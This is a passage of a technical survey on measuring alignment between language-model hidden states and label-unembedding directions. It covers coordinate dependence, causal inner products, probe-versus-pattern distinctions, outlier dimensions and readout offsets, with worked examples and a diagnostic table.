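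A rough calculation shows how this can produce a mismatch between a word's output vector and its class mean. The centred matrix, with one row per word and one column per context, factors as $A \Lambda B^\top$. If words and contexts each receive the square root of the singular values $\lambda_i$, word $c$'s output vector has coordinates $\lambda_i^{1/2} A_{ci}$. Its class mean adds up the contexts that precede the word, which multiplies each coordinate by $\lambda_i$ and gives $\lambda_i^{3/2} A_{ci}$. The two vectors point the same way if all the nonzero singular values are equal, as they are for balanced classes with one correct label per context. In natural language the singular values differ widely, so the class mean gives more weight to the dominant patterns in the data than the output vector does.

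## How the choice of coordinates changes the result

Cosines and shares of variance depend on lengths and angles in the space of hidden states. A model's outputs do not fully determine these lengths and angles, because one can often describe the same model with different weights and hidden states. These descriptions give the same predictions and accuracy, but they can give different cosines.

### Folding the gains into the unembedding matrix

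The final normalisation step multiplies each coordinate of the state by a learned gain, and the output layer then takes dot products. If $n$ is the normalised state before this multiplication and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the logit of a token with unembedding vector $w$ is

$$w \cdot (\Gamma n) = (\Gamma w) \cdot n.$$

Instead of applying the gains to the state, one can therefore multiply them into the unembedding matrix, which is called folding. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) fold the gains as a first step in compressing language models, and they point out that this only changes the order of operations.

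For example, a model might have two coordinates, with gains of 4 and 1, and a label difference $w_+ - w_-$ of $(1,2)$. Four reviews have the normalised states $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the first two reviews are positive.

| | Gains applied to the states | Gains folded into the output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| State of the first review | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Label difference | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
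| Logit difference for the first review | 6 | 6 |
| Label-restricted accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Mean-based alignment | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine of the first state with the label difference | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Cosine of the class gap with the label difference | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Variance-based alignment | 24% | 50% |
| Effective dimension | 1.12 | 2 |

Mean-based alignment stays the same because a state's projection onto $u$ is its logit difference divided by the length of $w_+ - w_-$. This length cancels in the ratio of the gap between the classes to their spread. The angle between the class gap and $u$ does change, even though it is part of mean-based alignment. Composite alignment also changes, from 0.94 to 2, because variance-based alignment is one of its factors.

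Folding can't change the sign of the cosine between a state and the label difference, or make a zero cosine nonzero, because the cosine's numerator is the logit difference, which folding leaves unchanged.

Rescaling the coordinates doesn't change a probe's accuracy if the probe can use any weights. If a coordinate is divided by 4, the probe needs a weight four times as large to use it in the same way. A penalty on squared weights is 16 times as large for that weight, so the probe may rely on the coordinate less and its accuracy may change. Yao and colleagues note that such a penalty is the same in two coordinate systems only if converting between them preserves distances. The separability score uses scikit-learn's default penalty, so folding could change the score slightly.

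### Any invertible map

Gain folding is a special case of a more general change. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and replace every state $h$ and every unembedding vector $w$ with

$$h' = A h, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w.$$

The logits stay the same because $w' \cdot h' = w^\top A^{-1} A h = w \cdot h$. Folding uses $A = \Gamma^{-1}$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that training depends on the hidden states and unembedding vectors only through the softmax probabilities, so the training objective does not favor any particular $A$.

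In two or more dimensions, if a state has a positive logit difference, we can choose the change of coordinates $A$ to give its cosine with the label difference any value above 0 and up to 1. The cosine between two states can even change sign, because $A$ multiplies both states and need not preserve their dot product.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such maps to two small image classifiers. The classifiers' predictions stayed the same, and their logits changed by at most about $10^{-5}$. The cosine between pairs of hidden states changed by 0.133 on average in a classifier of handwritten digits and by 0.050 in a classifier of colour photographs. Cain also compared each state's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and found a Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either)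 of 0.72 in both classifiers. Cain takes this to mean that roughly 28 per cent of the neighbours changed, but it corresponds to about 16 per cent, because each replacement removes one neighbour from the numerator and adds one to the denominator. The algebra also applies to language models, but these experiments don't show how large the changes would be there.

### The causal inner product

Because the coordinates can be chosen freely, Park and colleagues base their inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, on the meanings of words. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. A causal inner product puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

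Finding it directly would require knowing the directions of very many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a causally separable one. This leads them to

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top C^{-1} b,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. Using this inner product is equivalent to multiplying the unembedding vectors by $C^{-1/2}$ and the states by $C^{1/2}$, then calculating ordinary cosines. The first multiplication is known as whitening, because it gives the unembedding vectors equal variance in every direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this construction to put states and output vectors in one space.

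With this inner product, the cosine between a state $h$ and the label difference $\delta_w = w_+ - w_-$ is

$$\frac{\delta_w \cdot h}{\sqrt{h^\top C h}\,\sqrt{\delta_w^\top C^{-1} \delta_w}}.$$

The numerator is the logit difference, and $\sqrt{h^\top C h}$ is the standard deviation of the model's logits over the whole vocabulary. The cosine is the same for every choice of $A$, because $C$ changes with the vectors, but it depends on tokens unrelated to the task, since they all contribute to $C$.

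Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between matched words, such as "king" and "queen", lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as verb forms. Adding the corresponding male-to-female direction to a final hidden state raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but left the logit of "King" relative to "king" roughly unchanged.

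Requiring right angles between separable concepts leaves $d$ free parameters in the inner product, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. They make the simplest choice, which gives the formula above.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* questions what the right angles show. It reports similar orthogonality after rerunning the code from a follow-up study by the same group with made-up categories, including one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Words for joy also had values spread around zero along the direction for sadness, although one would expect negative values. An untrained, random unembedding matrix gave similar results. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted right angles would hold for any consistent set of categories, even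 an arbitrary one. With fewer dimensions, they would still hold approximately.

This objection seriously weakens orthogonality as evidence that the inner product captures meaning. The inner product still has the algebraic advantage of giving the same cosines in all coordinates, and the objection doesn't affect the separate evidence from changing LLaMA-2's hidden states.

Three of the same researchers later criticised the earlier approach themselves. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, observe that keeping a particular logit difference constant doesn't keep the probabilities constant, because other tokens also enter the softmax. They propose treating two states as close when they give similar probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. For a small change $\Delta$ in the state, this divergence is approximately

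$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}(w \mid h)\,\Delta,$$

where the covariance weights each unembedding vector by the token's current probability. The appropriate way to measure distance therefore varies from state to state. If a model is almost certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", for example, only directions that distinguish these two words matter much. No single inner product can reproduce this for every state. Both papers study the output layer, and they leave open how the geometry extends to intermediate layers.

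### What the normalisation layers permit

Changing coordinates throughout a transformer is much harder than changing them just before the unembedding matrix, because the normalisation steps inside the network have to give matching results in the old and new coordinates.

RMS normalisation divides a state by a number proportional to its length. Rotating the state doesn't change its length, so with the gains folded into the neighbouring weights, any rotation $Q$ satisfies

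$$\mathrm{norm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{norm}(h).$$

Ashkboos and colleagues use this to prove that one can rotate every hidden state in such a network without changing its output. Each component that reads from the hidden state undoes the rotation before its nonlinear step, and each component that writes to the state applies it again. *QuaRot* (2024), another compression method, relies on the same result. An arbitrary invertible map would generally change the output because it changes the lengths of different states by different factors. When its argument involves normalisation layers, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore replaces general invertible matrices with orthogonal ones, which include rotations and reflections.

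Layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this subtraction is compatible only with rotations that keep this direction or reverse it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this restriction by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, which leaves only RMS normalisation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same conversion.

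Rotating the states and output vectors together preserves all cosines, variance shares and effective dimensions. This suggests reading the final-layer state after normalisation but before the gains, and folding the gains into the unembedding matrix. The rotations described above then can't change the cosine between the state and the label difference. This convention makes the cosine reproducible, but Euclidean angles may not be the ones that matter for the model's behaviour.

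Where in the network the vectors are measured also matters. Attention heads compare vectors called queries and keys by taking their dot products. Yao and colleagues show that, without rotary position encoding, any invertible map on the queries has a compensating map on the keys that leaves the dot products unchanged. Rotary encoding restricts these maps, but different planes can still be rescaled by different amounts, so cosines between keys remain arbitrary. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but they argue that generalizing beyond it requires evidence that the result is stable across random seeds and training runs.

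### Why a probe's weights differ from the class gap

Even in fixed coordinates, the direction in which two classes differ usually isn't the best direction for telling them apart. Haufe and colleagues (2014), writing about brain imaging, use "pattern" for the direction of a signal in the data and "filter" for the weights that extract it.

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and their hidden states have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Within each class, the states are normally distributed, with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The gap between the means, $\delta = (2,0)$, has cosine 1 with the first axis. Classifying reviews by the sign of the first coordinate gives an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 per cent.

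The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless alone. But it helps in combination with the first, because the two coordinates share most of their noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the means at 2 and reduces the within-class variance from 1 to 0.19. The accuracy is then $\Phi(1/\sqrt{0.19})$, or 98.9 per cent. This is the best possible linear readout, and its weights follow from the general formula

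$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \delta \propto (1, -0.9),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its cosine with the first axis is only 0.74.

Multiplying the filter's weights by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. In the example, $\Sigma$ times $(1,-0.9)$ is $(0.19, 0)$, which points along the class gap. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction when the noise within each class is equal in every direction. A change of coordinates can always make the noise equal in this way, and in the example it raises the cosine from 0.74 to 1 without changing either readout's accuracy.

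The output layer uses the label-difference direction as weights on the hidden state, so this direction is a filter. If a model's label difference were $(1,-0.9)$, its label-restricted accuracy would be 98.9 per cent, and the cosine between the label difference and the gap between class means would be 0.74. If training then aligned the label difference with that gap, the cosine would rise to 1 and accuracy would fall to 84.1 per cent. A low cosine therefore does not by itself show that the output layer classifies the states badly. The same applies to self-duality, which compares output vectors with class means.

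A change of coordinates by a matrix $A$ multiplies differences between hidden states by $A$ and weight vectors by $A^{-\top}$. Park and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to criticise the common practice of adding a probe's weights to a hidden state, which they call a "type mismatch".

Saurez and colleagues also infer a direction in the hidden states from a readout vector. They argue that states requiring the same output differ only at right angles to the readout vector, so the relevant information must lie along it. Adding a vector whose dot product with the readout is zero does leave the output unchanged in any coordinates. But splitting a state into that part and a part along the readout requires choosing which directions count as perpendicular. In the worked case, the readout is along $(1,-0.9)$ while the class means differ along $(1,0)$. In one of their tests, the hidden state for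 a class word, such as "France", was more similar to states from its own class than to states from other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of LLaMA3-8B's attention heads, depending on the dataset. This test compares states with other states, so it doesn't test the inference from a readout vector to the direction of a feature.

### A few very large dimensions

A few coordinates can account for most of the result of a geometric measure. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, of which one has a variance of 10,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. The large coordinate has 71 per cent of the total variance. If $u$ is at right angles to it, leaving that coordinate out would multiply variance-based alignment by 3.4 without changing any logit difference.

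Cosines between states are just as sensitive. If one coordinate equals 100 in every state and the other 4,095 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, two unrelated states have a cosine of about 0.71. Subtracting the mean state brings the cosine close to zero, but it doesn't solve the problem when the large coordinate varies from state to state, as in the first example.

Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B that show the effect in a real model. They used cosine similarity to compare the covariance matrices of different layers. With the outlier dimensions included, the cosines mostly reflected whether both layers contained the outliers. The gradual drift between layers became visible only when they excluded those dimensions.

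Leaving out outlier dimensions can make a measurement more informative about the rest of the space, but the model may still depend on them. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing one outlier dimension severely harmed a model's performance. It is therefore best to report results with and without the outliers. Rotating the states spreads an outlier over many coordinates without changing its direction's share of the variance, so checking individual coordinates may not reveal it. The gains can also shrink or enlarge an outlier, which is another reason to specify whether the state includes them.

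### Cosines between random vectors

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$ it is approximately normally distributed, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The expected absolute cosine is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

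or about 0.012 for $d = 4{,}096$. A cosine of 0.05 may look negligible, but it is more than three standard deviations from zero.

Reporting the best of several comparisons raises the baseline expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between a fixed direction and a set of independent random ones averages about 0.018 for two random directions, 0.029 for ten and 0.043 for a hundred. Singular alignment already takes the better of two comparisons, so a study that also reports only its best layer or best pair of label words needs an even higher baseline.

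*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-zero cosines between concepts support a claim of orthogonality only if they are clearly smaller in magnitude than $1/\sqrt{d}$, because random vectors in $d$ dimensions already have cosines of about that size.

The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of hidden states. For two states drawn independently from a centred distribution, the average squared dot product divided by the product of their average squared lengths is exactly 1 over the effective dimension. If the effective dimension is 100 and no single direction dominates, unrelated states typically have cosines of around 0.1 in size, even if the model has 4,096 coordinates. Measured baselines are therefore safer than the formula. For the cosine between a class gap and the label difference, one can get a baseline by using pairs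 of unrelated words, as for singular alignment, or by shuffling the true labels. Shuffling tests the class gap instead of the label direction.

### What to report with a cosine

Yao and colleagues recommend that a study name the objects it compares, the procedure that produced them, the property it claims and the place in the network where it read the states. For a cosine with a label direction, this means saying whether the other vector is a single state, a difference between class means or a probe's weights, and whether the label direction is one unembedding vector or a difference between two. Readers also need to know the layer, whether the gains are applied to the states or the output vectors, which inner product the study used, and whether it centred the states or removed any dimensions. To work out what cosine to expect by chance, they need the number of dimensions and the number of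 layers or label pairs the study tried.

A complete statement might read: "The difference between the class means has a Euclidean cosine of 0.12 with the label-difference direction at the last layer, with the gains folded into the unembedding matrix. We chose the layer and the labels in advance and kept all 4,096 dimensions. Across 1,000 random pairs of unrelated words, the average absolute cosine with the same difference between class means was 0.03."

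## When the measures must agree and when they come apart

You can calculate every measure by hand for two normally distributed classes in a plane. Four such pairs, all equally easy for a probe to separate, are enough to make most of the measures disagree.

### Four clouds with the same probe accuracy

Half the reviews are positive and half are negative. The table gives the mean of the positive states, and the negative states have the opposite mean. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently. The label-difference direction $u$ points in the positive direction along the first axis. The vocabulary contains only the two labels, and the output layer has no bias terms.

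Singular alignment here compares $u$ with the top singular vector alone. Yang and colleagues take the better of the top two, which would give 1 in all four cases. (Case D has nothing to do with the symbol $D$, which still stands for mean-based alignment.)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the positive states | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Within-class variances, east–west and north–south | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 25 | 25, 1 |
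| Variances of the whole cloud | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 25 | 25, 5 |
| Probe accuracy | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Effective dimension | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Label-restricted readout | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Mean-based alignment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Variance-based alignment | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Singular alignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Composite alignment | 3.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

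The class means are 4 units apart in every case, which adds $4^2/4 = 4$ to the variance along the axis between them. In A the variances are 5 and 1, so variance-based alignment is 5/6 and effective dimension is $6^2/(5^2+1^2)$. In C the variances are 5 and 25, so alignment is 5/30 and effective dimension is $30^2/(5^2+25^2)$.

The probe accuracy in the table is the best that any linear boundary can achieve. *A primer on linear classification with missing data* (2024) gives the lowest possible error rate for equally common normal classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Delta = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$ is the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. $\Delta$ is 4 in all four cases, so the highest possible accuracy is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7 per cent. A real probe needs plenty of training data to come close to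 this.

Probe accuracy and effective dimension don't depend on $u$, so they can't distinguish A from B or C from D. B is the same cloud as A after a quarter turn, and its readout is at chance because the classes differ only along the north-south axis.

D has the same fault as B, plus a lot of east–west variation unrelated to sentiment. Variance-based and singular alignment are as high as in A, but the readout is still no better than chance. In C, the irrelevant variation runs from north to south. It lowers variance-based alignment to 0.17 and singular alignment to 0, but the output layer classifies the reviews as well as before.

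Statisticians have long known that the directions with the most variance do not always separate two groups. *Feature Learning and Classification in Neuroimaging* (2018) makes the same point about brain scans and suggests ranking directions by the distance between the group means relative to the spread. The second singular vector ranks first by this measure in both C and D.

Composite alignment is zero in the two cases where the readout fails, because one of its factors, mean-based alignment, is zero there. But it is five times as large in A as in C, although the readout is equally accurate in both. Only mean-based alignment tracks the readout's accuracy in all four cases.

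A and C could be the same predictor in different coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate of every state by 5 and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by 5, A becomes C and no logit changes. Rescaling the first coordinate in the same way turns B into D.

### Moving the cloud off the boundary

Adding (5, 0) to every state of A moves the mean of the positive states to (7, 0) and the mean of the negative states to (3, 0). Nearly all states of both classes are then on the positive side of the output layer's threshold. The output layer classifies the positive reviews correctly but only about one in 740 of the negative reviews, so label-restricted accuracy falls to 50.1 per cent.

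More generally, let $m$ be the position along $u$ of the midpoint between the class means, and $s$ the standard deviation within each class. Positive states are then centred $D/2 + m/s$ standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, and negative states $D/2 - m/s$. The accuracy for equally common normal classes is

$$\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2} + \frac{m}{s}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2} - \frac{m}{s}\right).$$

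*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) derives the equivalent formula for the error rate. In A, a shift of one unit lowers accuracy to 92.0 per cent, a shift of two units to 75.0 per cent, and a shift of three units to 57.9 per cent.

The shift also affects the maximum separability $S^*$, because its boundary has to pass through the origin. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to $u$ puts the class means at $7\cos\theta$ and $3\cos\theta$, with a standard deviation of 1. Its accuracy is

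$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(7\cos\theta) + \Phi(-3\cos\theta)\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\cos^2\theta = \ln(7/3)/20$. The best direction is therefore 78 degrees from $u$, and it classifies only 59.7 per cent of the reviews correctly. A probe with an intercept still reaches 97.7 per cent, far above the supposed ceiling.

| | A | A, shifted by 5 | A, with a competing token |
|---|---|---|---|
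| Full-vocabulary readout | 97.7% | 50.1% | 0% |
| Label-restricted readout | 97.7% | 50.1% | 97.7% |
| AUROC of the logit difference | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Probe with an intercept | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| $S^*$, without an intercept | 97.7% | 59.7% | 97.7% |
| Mean-based alignment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance-based alignment | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Singular alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Composite alignment | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
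| Effective dimension | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, has separate numbers for poor separation and a misplaced threshold. Let $H$ be the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and $F_A$ the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$:

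$$d' = z(H) - z(F_A), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big(z(H) + z(F_A)\big),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. When A moves one unit east, $H$ is $\Phi(3)$ and $F_A$ is $\Phi(-1)$, so $d'$ is 4 and $c$ is −1. For normal classes with equal spread, sensitivity is the same as mean-based alignment, and the criterion is $-m/s$.

With the five-unit shift, a model would probably call all of 500 positive reviews positive, which gives a hit rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. We can still recover $D$ from the logit differences. The projection of a random positive state minus that of a random negative one has mean $Ds$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$, so it is above zero with probability $\Phi(D/\sqrt2)$. This probability is the AUROC, so $D = \sqrt2\,z(\text{AUROC})$. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the same conversion to measure how well language models' answers separate two classes.

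Real models have large offsets. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measured them in 90 combinations of model, prompt wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy declined steadily as the offset grew relative to the spread of the logit differences (Spearman correlation −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the model separated the classes.

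The formula above predicts this if the standard deviation is taken over both classes together. An offset of two such standard deviations equals $2s\sqrt{1+D^2/4}$. Because this offset grows with the separation, accuracy can't exceed about 52 per cent for any $D$.

A 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same work had both a misplaced threshold and an imperfect readout direction. Its written answers were at chance, but the AUROC of its logit difference was 0.887. The sensitivity was 1.72 along the model's readout direction and 2.28 along a probe's direction. If the classes are normally distributed and the threshold is well placed, these correspond to accuracies of 81 and 87 per cent. The misplaced threshold therefore lowered the model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and the imperfect direction lowered it by about 7.

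### Adding a competing token

The last column of the table keeps A where it was, adds a line break to the vocabulary, and gives every state a third coordinate of 10. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "positive", (−1, 0, 0) for "negative" and (0, 0, 1) for the line break, so the line break scores 10 on every review. A label can outscore it only if the first coordinate is above 10 or below −10, which is at least eight standard deviations from either class mean. Full-vocabulary accuracy is therefore effectively zero, but the choice between the labels is as accurate as before.

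The constant coordinate adds no variance and no gap between the classes, so it changes none of the geometric measures. But without it or a bias term, the line break couldn't outscore both labels everywhere. If each token's score is $w \cdot h$, reversing $h$ flips the sign of every score, so a token that outscores both labels on $h$ scores below both on $-h$.

In this example, the two labels have a combined probability of only about 0.03 per cent at a class mean. To guard against such cases, Laubrock excludes a condition from statistical comparisons when the two answer words have a combined probability below 30 per cent.

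A milder version of the problem appears in the work on offsets. An 8-billion-parameter model gave neither answer word in 113 of 1,200 free-form responses, and 93.7 per cent of its other responses were correct. Counting the 113 as errors lowers its accuracy to about 85 per cent, even though the model is no worse at choosing between the two answers.

### When mean-based alignment predicts the readout

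When two classes are equally common and normally distributed along $u$ with the same spread, the accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$ if the midpoint between their means is on the boundary, because $m$ is then zero. The distribution in other directions doesn't affect the accuracy, which is why it is the same for A and C.

A weaker guarantee holds without normality or equal spread. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random variable can fall a given distance below its mean. Applying it to equally common classes on either side of the boundary gives

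$$\text{accuracy} \ge \frac{D^2}{4 + D^2}.$$

The guarantee is 80 per cent for $D = 4$ and becomes better than chance only above $D = 2$.

A readout can be accurate even when $D$ is low. Suppose 99 per cent of the positive states are at 0.1 along $u$ and the rest are at 100, and the negative states mirror them. The readout is always right, but the few extreme states increase the spread so much that $D$ is only 0.22. Comparing $D$ with $\sqrt2\,z(\text{AUROC})$ is a good way to detect this, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the states along $u$.

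### When the variance measures agree too

Variance-based and singular alignment need stronger conditions. Luo and Durrant (2017), in *Maximum Margin Principal Components*, analyse the same kind of example in any number of dimensions. The class means are at $\pm a$ on the first axis, $\lambda_i$ is the within-class variance along axis $i$, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the two classes. The top singular vector lies along the first axis if

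$$\lambda_1 + 4\pi_+\pi_- a^2 > \lambda_i \quad \text{for every other axis } i.$$

The left-hand side is 5 in both A and C, but the largest competing variance is 1 in A and 25 in C. If the north–south variance rose gradually from 1 to 25, accuracy would stay the same throughout, while variance-based alignment would decline smoothly and singular alignment would drop from 1 to 0 as the variance passed 5.

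Class imbalance can have the same effect. With a north–south variance of 4, singular alignment is 1 when the classes are equally common. With nine positive reviews for every negative one, $4\pi_+\pi_- a^2$ falls from 4 to 1.44, the left-hand side falls to 2.44, and singular alignment becomes 0. The output layer still classifies 97.7 per cent of each class correctly.

Luo and Durrant expect the condition to hold in most classification problems because the variance between classes is usually larger than the variance within them. This is doubtful for hidden states, which can have a few dimensions of very high variance that are unrelated to the label.

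A single quantity can guarantee that all the measures agree. It is the class gap's share of the total variance, the suggested correction to composite alignment:

$$F = \frac{g^2}{4T},$$

where $g$ is the gap between the class means along $u$ and $T$ is the total variance. For equally common classes whose midpoint is on the boundary, an $F$ above one half sets a limit on every measure:

| Measure | Limit | Limit for A, where $F = 0.67$ | Actual value for A | Limit at $F = 0.9$ |
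|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based alignment | at least $F$ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Label-restricted readout | at least $F$ | 67% | 97.7% | 90% |
| Mean-based alignment, if $g > 0$ | at least $2\sqrt{F/(1-F)}$ | 2.83 | 4 | 6 |
| Singular alignment | at least $\sqrt F$ | 0.82 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Effective dimension | at most $1/F^2$ | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.23 |

These limits assume that $g$ is positive, so that each class lies on its own label's side. The first limit holds because the class gap is only part of the variance along $u$. The gap's share of that variance is $D^2/(4+D^2)$, which is at least $F$, its share of the total variance. Cantelli's inequality then gives the limit on the readout, and solving for $D$ gives the limit on mean-based alignment.

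For singular alignment, let $p$ be the top singular vector's share of the variance and $k$ its squared cosine with $u$. The other singular vectors each have a share of at most $1-p$, so

$$\text{VA} \le p\,k + (1-p)(1-k).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of $k$ and $1-k$. No direction has more variance than the top singular vector, so $p$ is at least VA and therefore above one half. The average thus gives more weight to $k$, so it can exceed one half only if $k$ is larger than $1-k$. The average is then at most $k$, so $k \ge \text{VA} \ge F$. Effective dimension is at most $1/p^2$, which gives the last limit.

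Complete neural collapse of two classes is the extreme case. Each class shrinks to a point and the difference between the two points lies along $u$, so $F = 1$.

A readout from high-dimensional hidden states can be highly accurate even when $F$ is well below one half. If the within-class variance is the same in each of 2,048 dimensions, $F$ exceeds one half only when $D$ is above about 90. At $D = 4$, the readout is 97.7 per cent accurate, but variance-based alignment is only 0.24 per cent. Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so the figures will differ, but a readout can still be nearly perfect when the share of variance is small.

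Accuracy can also be high when the cosine is small. If the class means are 40 within-class standard deviations apart and the line between them has a cosine of 0.1 with $u$, their gap along $u$ is 4 standard deviations. With equal within-class variance in every direction, singular alignment is only 0.1, but accuracy is 97.7 per cent.

### From a pattern of results to a diagnosis

Swapping the two class means in A has the same effect as flipping every label. Mean-based alignment becomes −4, and the readout is correct on only 2.3 per cent of the reviews. An offset couldn't reverse the classes like this, because it preserves the order of the logit differences, so an AUROC clearly below one half means the readout orders the classes backwards.

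Laubrock found a reversal when asking models whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. On newspaper segments, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a sensitivity of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.24, so it tended to rank the texts in the wrong order. Accuracy can hide such a reversal when the scores are also offset toward one answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, so their accuracy mostly reflected how often that answer was correct.

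The reversal can be almost complete when the answer symbols are arbitrary. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for "supported" and "A" otherwise, and the AUROC was 0.03 for one order of the options.

A reversal can also depend on the kind of text. Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to short chat messages, where their median sensitivity for Gemma 3 was −0.46. A fixed direction can therefore be right for one collection of texts and backwards for another, so the diagnosis is worth repeating on each dataset.

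A new classifier's higher accuracy doesn't necessarily show what was wrong with the old one. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) replaces the output layer with a rule that assigns each final hidden state to the class whose mean hidden state is nearest, with the means estimated from separate examples. Across six models and ten datasets, this rule outperformed methods based on label-token probabilities by about 20 to 50 per cent.

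The nearest-mean rule would reach 97.7 per cent in all four cases here, in the shifted case, and in the case with a competing token. The rule changes the direction, moves the threshold, and ignores other tokens at once, so its success is compatible with any of the three faults. Changing only the threshold would test for an offset, and restricting the choice to the labels would test for competing tokens.

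The table below covers balanced two-label data. Several rows can apply at once, as they did for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. On 1,000 reviews, chance accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 52 per cent accuracy is not evidence of a working readout.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and label-restricted readout both near chance | The label is not linearly available at this layer, or the probe had too little data | Train the probe on more examples and test other layers |
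| Probe high; label-restricted readout and AUROC near chance; mean-based alignment near 0 | The classes differ in a direction that the output layer doesn't use, as in B and D | Compare the class gap with $u$, and at earlier layers try a tuned or Jacobian lens |
| Label-restricted readout near chance; AUROC and mean-based alignment high | An offset puts both classes on the same side of the threshold | Move the threshold to the midpoint between the class means, using separate examples |
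| Label-restricted readout high; full-vocabulary readout low | Other tokens outscore the labels | Find the winning tokens and the total probability of the labels |
| AUROC well below one half; mean-based alignment negative | The readout orders the classes backwards | Check the label coding, then try other answer words and datasets |
| Readout and mean-based alignment high; variance-based or singular alignment low | Variation unrelated to the label dominates the cloud, as in C, or is spread over many dimensions | Calculate $F$ and look for a few very large dimensions |
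| Variance-based or singular alignment high; mean-based alignment near 0 | The variation along $u$ is unrelated to the label, as in D | Test whether text length or another feature predicts the position along $u$ |
| Readout and AUROC high; mean-based alignment low | A few extreme states inflate the within-class spread | Plot the projections onto $u$ and recalculate without the extreme states |

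## Measurements during in-context learning

Solved examples in a prompt can raise a model's classification accuracy from almost zero to about 80 per cent. Yang and colleagues measured how the hidden states change and concluded that the examples mainly improve alignment and have little effect on separability. Their results support this, but "alignment" here covers two improvements. The model gets better at choosing between the labels, and it also starts answering with label words, which accounts for much of the gain.

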